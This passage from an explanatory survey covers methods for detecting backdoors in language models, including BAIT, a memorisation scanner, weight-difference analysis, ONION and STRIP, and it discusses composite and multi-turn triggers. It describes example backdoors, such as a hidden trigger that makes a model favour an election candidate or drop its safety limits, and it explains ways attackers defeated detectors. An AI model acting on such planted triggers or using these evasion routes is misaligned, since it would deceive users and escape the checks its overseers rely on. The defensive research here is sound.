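BFClass can handle randomly placed triggers because it looks for the suspicious word separately in each text. However, it assumes that the trigger is a single word that looks out of place, so a natural sentence, or two words that act only together, would be harder to find. It also needs the model's training data, which someone who has downloaded a finished model usually doesn't have.

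### Searching for the attacker's answer

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of trigger position by searching for what the attacker wants the model to write. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer every triggered prompt with "Click this link for more information". Because the same words follow "Click" in every poisoned example, the model may learn to finish the sentence that way whenever an answer starts with "Click", even without the trigger.

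BAIT looks for such a sentence in four steps:

1. Take 20 clean prompts, and start the model's answer to each one with the same token.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the prompts.
3. If the model strongly favours one continuation on all the prompts, add it and look at the next token.
4. Repeat this for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if one of the resulting sentences scores above a threshold.

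In a clean model, answers that start with "Click" should soon differ, because the prompts are about different things. BAIT also follows several likely continuations at once, so one bad estimate doesn't end the search. It needs only the model's output probabilities. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it has to check 32,000 starting tokens rather than all 32,000⁷ possible seven-token answers.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and six kinds of attack. Its average AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods adapted from earlier work, most of which search for a trigger. BAIT also scored 1.00 in the language-model round of the TrojAI competition.

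BAIT works best when the attacker wants one particular text. The backdoor that lengthens summaries has no such text, since every summary is different.

BAIT also fails on a trigger that has no words. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the backdoor activates when a prompt reaches a certain length, such as 90 tokens. BAIT either found no meaningful answer in these models or returned an unrelated one. It raised no false alarms on the clean versions.

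### Letting the model repeat its training examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner uses the tendency of language models to memorise their training data. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, then lets the model continue the text. Backdoored models often write out poisoned training examples, including the trigger.

The scanner generates 510 texts in this way and looks for strings that keep recurring. It then puts pieces of those strings, 2, 5 or 10 tokens long, in front of ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of a trigger:

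- The model pays little attention to the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt.
- Its next words become more predictable.
- Its answer differs a lot from the one it gives without the candidate.

Khilar reports that this scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights and mainly had fixed triggers. Attackers might evade the scanner by training the model to ignore phrases that almost match the trigger.

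A moving trigger should cause little trouble in the first half of this method, because the same string recurs in the leaked examples wherever the attacker put it. The examples may also show where in the prompt it belongs. The second half always puts the candidate first, so a trigger that works only at the end of a prompt may have no effect. Moving the candidate to the end would make the attention test useless, because these models process text from left to right and no later part of the prompt could attend to it.

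### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method needs neither a prompt nor an insertion point, because it never runs the suspect model. It compares the model's weights with those of the trusted model from which someone fine-tuned it. For each token k, it calculates

σ(k) = ‖ΔW × x(k)‖

where ΔW is the change in a group of weights and x(k) is the signal that the token normally produces at that layer. A large σ means that fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to that token.

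σ alone is a poor guide because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the rankings from two unrelated clean models. The method therefore measures how many standard deviations each σ is above its average in clean fine-tuned models. It then takes each token's highest value across several early layers and returns the top-ranked token.

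For example, when the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It returned part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main test. In a detection test, it flagged every backdoored model and none of the 6 clean ones, after a correction for differences in training.

Most of these triggers were at the start of the prompt, but during development Khilar also put one, "(Zenith protocol)", at the end. The method returned "protocol" for all three models with this trigger. The test is small, but the result fits the method's design, since the calculation searches for the token that matters regardless of its position.

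Khilar tested the method only on models with up to half a billion weights, and an attacker who knows the formula can defeat it. When the backdoor training also penalised a high σ for the trigger, the method failed on both triggers tested, while the attack still succeeded every time. Other attackers excluded the layers the method examines from the backdoor training and changed them randomly instead, which also defeated the method in all eight models without weakening the backdoor.

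### Checking prompts and answers during use

Defenders can also inspect inputs for text triggers without knowing their position. ONION removes each word in turn, checks whether the remaining text becomes more natural, and deletes the words that seem out of place. Li, Mekala and colleagues used it as a comparison. Against randomly placed trigger words, it cut the attack's success rate from more than 90% to between 17% and 19%. It also lowered accuracy on clean film reviews by five to six percentage points, because it deleted some useful words.

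Other methods are based on the model's behaviour. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that backdoored models write the attacker's text with unusually high and steady confidence, which they call "sequence lock". This sign can reveal a backdoor regardless of the trigger's position but, like BAIT, only if the attacker wants the model to produce a particular text.

Signals inside the model can also show very clearly that a trigger is present. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) broke the internal signals of the Gaperon models into thousands of features. Single features separated prompts with the Latin trigger from other text almost perfectly, with F1 scores up to 1.00. But the researchers chose those features using prompts they knew contained the trigger, and read them at the trigger's last token, at the end of the prompt. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose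 features this way or tell which token to read.

STRIP, which mixes an input with others and checks whether the answer stays the same, has trouble detecting the length trigger in *MetaBackdoor*. For prompts of 25 to 34 tokens, the backdoored model's answers varied about as much as a clean model's. Mixing in other text reveals the backdoor only if the added text reliably pushes the prompt past the trigger length.

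### Triggers in two parts of a prompt

A composite backdoor attack on a language model uses two or more keys, often in different parts of the prompt, such as the instruction and the text it refers to. Shen, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a model that gives a neutral answer to a question about voting, but recommends a particular candidate if the question contains both the word "Asian" and the tag "#election24#".

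Reese and colleagues explain that, as with the hat and bow tie, the attacker trains the model so that neither key works alone. Neither key then ranks among the ten best tokens, so a token-by-token search never tries them together. Trying every pair from a list of 41,000 tokens would take about 1.7 billion tests, even if each key were a single token and both positions were known.

BAIT should be less affected because it doesn't search for the keys. Reese and colleagues describe tests of BAIT on composite attacks in which each key was a random sentence of up to ten words. BAIT's high average score includes these attacks, but the report gives no separate score for them.

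The Microsoft scanner might get the model to leak a training example that contains both keys, and a person reading the example might notice them. But the scanner's next step tests one continuous string at a time, so it would probably reject each key as harmless unless the two were close together.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests its method on a trigger in two places. The backdoor removes a model's safety limits when a prompt is placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method didn't find the lines, but it produced a group of prompts about playing an old-fashioned character to get around safety rules. None of these prompts activated the backdoor, so they would give an investigator a useful hint but not proof.

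A defender who finds only one key may be able to block the attack. Khilar deleted the recovered token from every prompt, which cut the success rate of six ordinary triggers from 100% to 5% on average. If a composite backdoor needs all its keys, deleting any one of them should stop the attack, wherever that key appears.

### Triggers split across a conversation

An attacker can also put the keys in different messages. Hao et al. and Tong et al. both studied this kind of attack in 2024. It is possible because a chat model normally processes the whole conversation for each reply, so a key from the first message is still part of the input when the third arrives.

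Suppose a backdoor activates only when a conversation contains both "harbor" and "lantern". A user mentions a harbor in the first message and a lantern in the third. An inspector that checks each message separately would miss the trigger, because neither word changes the model's answer on its own. Deleting words from the third message and running it alone would reveal nothing, because the backdoor isn't active without the first message. Lowering the alarm threshold wouldn't help much either, since each message may look exactly like a clean one.

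The inspector therefore needs the same input as the model. It could delete one earlier message at a time and check whether the latest answer changes sharply. If the backdoor needs both keys, removing either message would disable it, so a conversation with ten messages needs only ten tests. This method can cause false alarms because people often refer back to earlier messages. For example, deleting "I'm allergic to nuts" should change a model's answer to a later question about recipes.

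Scanning the model in advance is harder. Ten user messages form 45 pairs that could hold the two keys. Multiplied by the 1.7 billion pairs of tokens, that makes about 76 billion possibilities, even if each key is a single token with a known place in its message. Methods that look for the attacker's answer or inspect the weights avoid this search, but the tests described above put the whole trigger in one prompt. A backdoor whose trigger is split across several messages might leave weaker traces.

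Part of a trigger may be outside the conversation. Some AI agents save notes and read them in later tasks, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the Microsoft scanner doesn't examine this kind of stored memory. If one key is in an old note and the other is in today's message, even an inspector that reads the whole conversation could miss the first key. The inspector would have to check everything the model receives, including notes and documents the user never sees.
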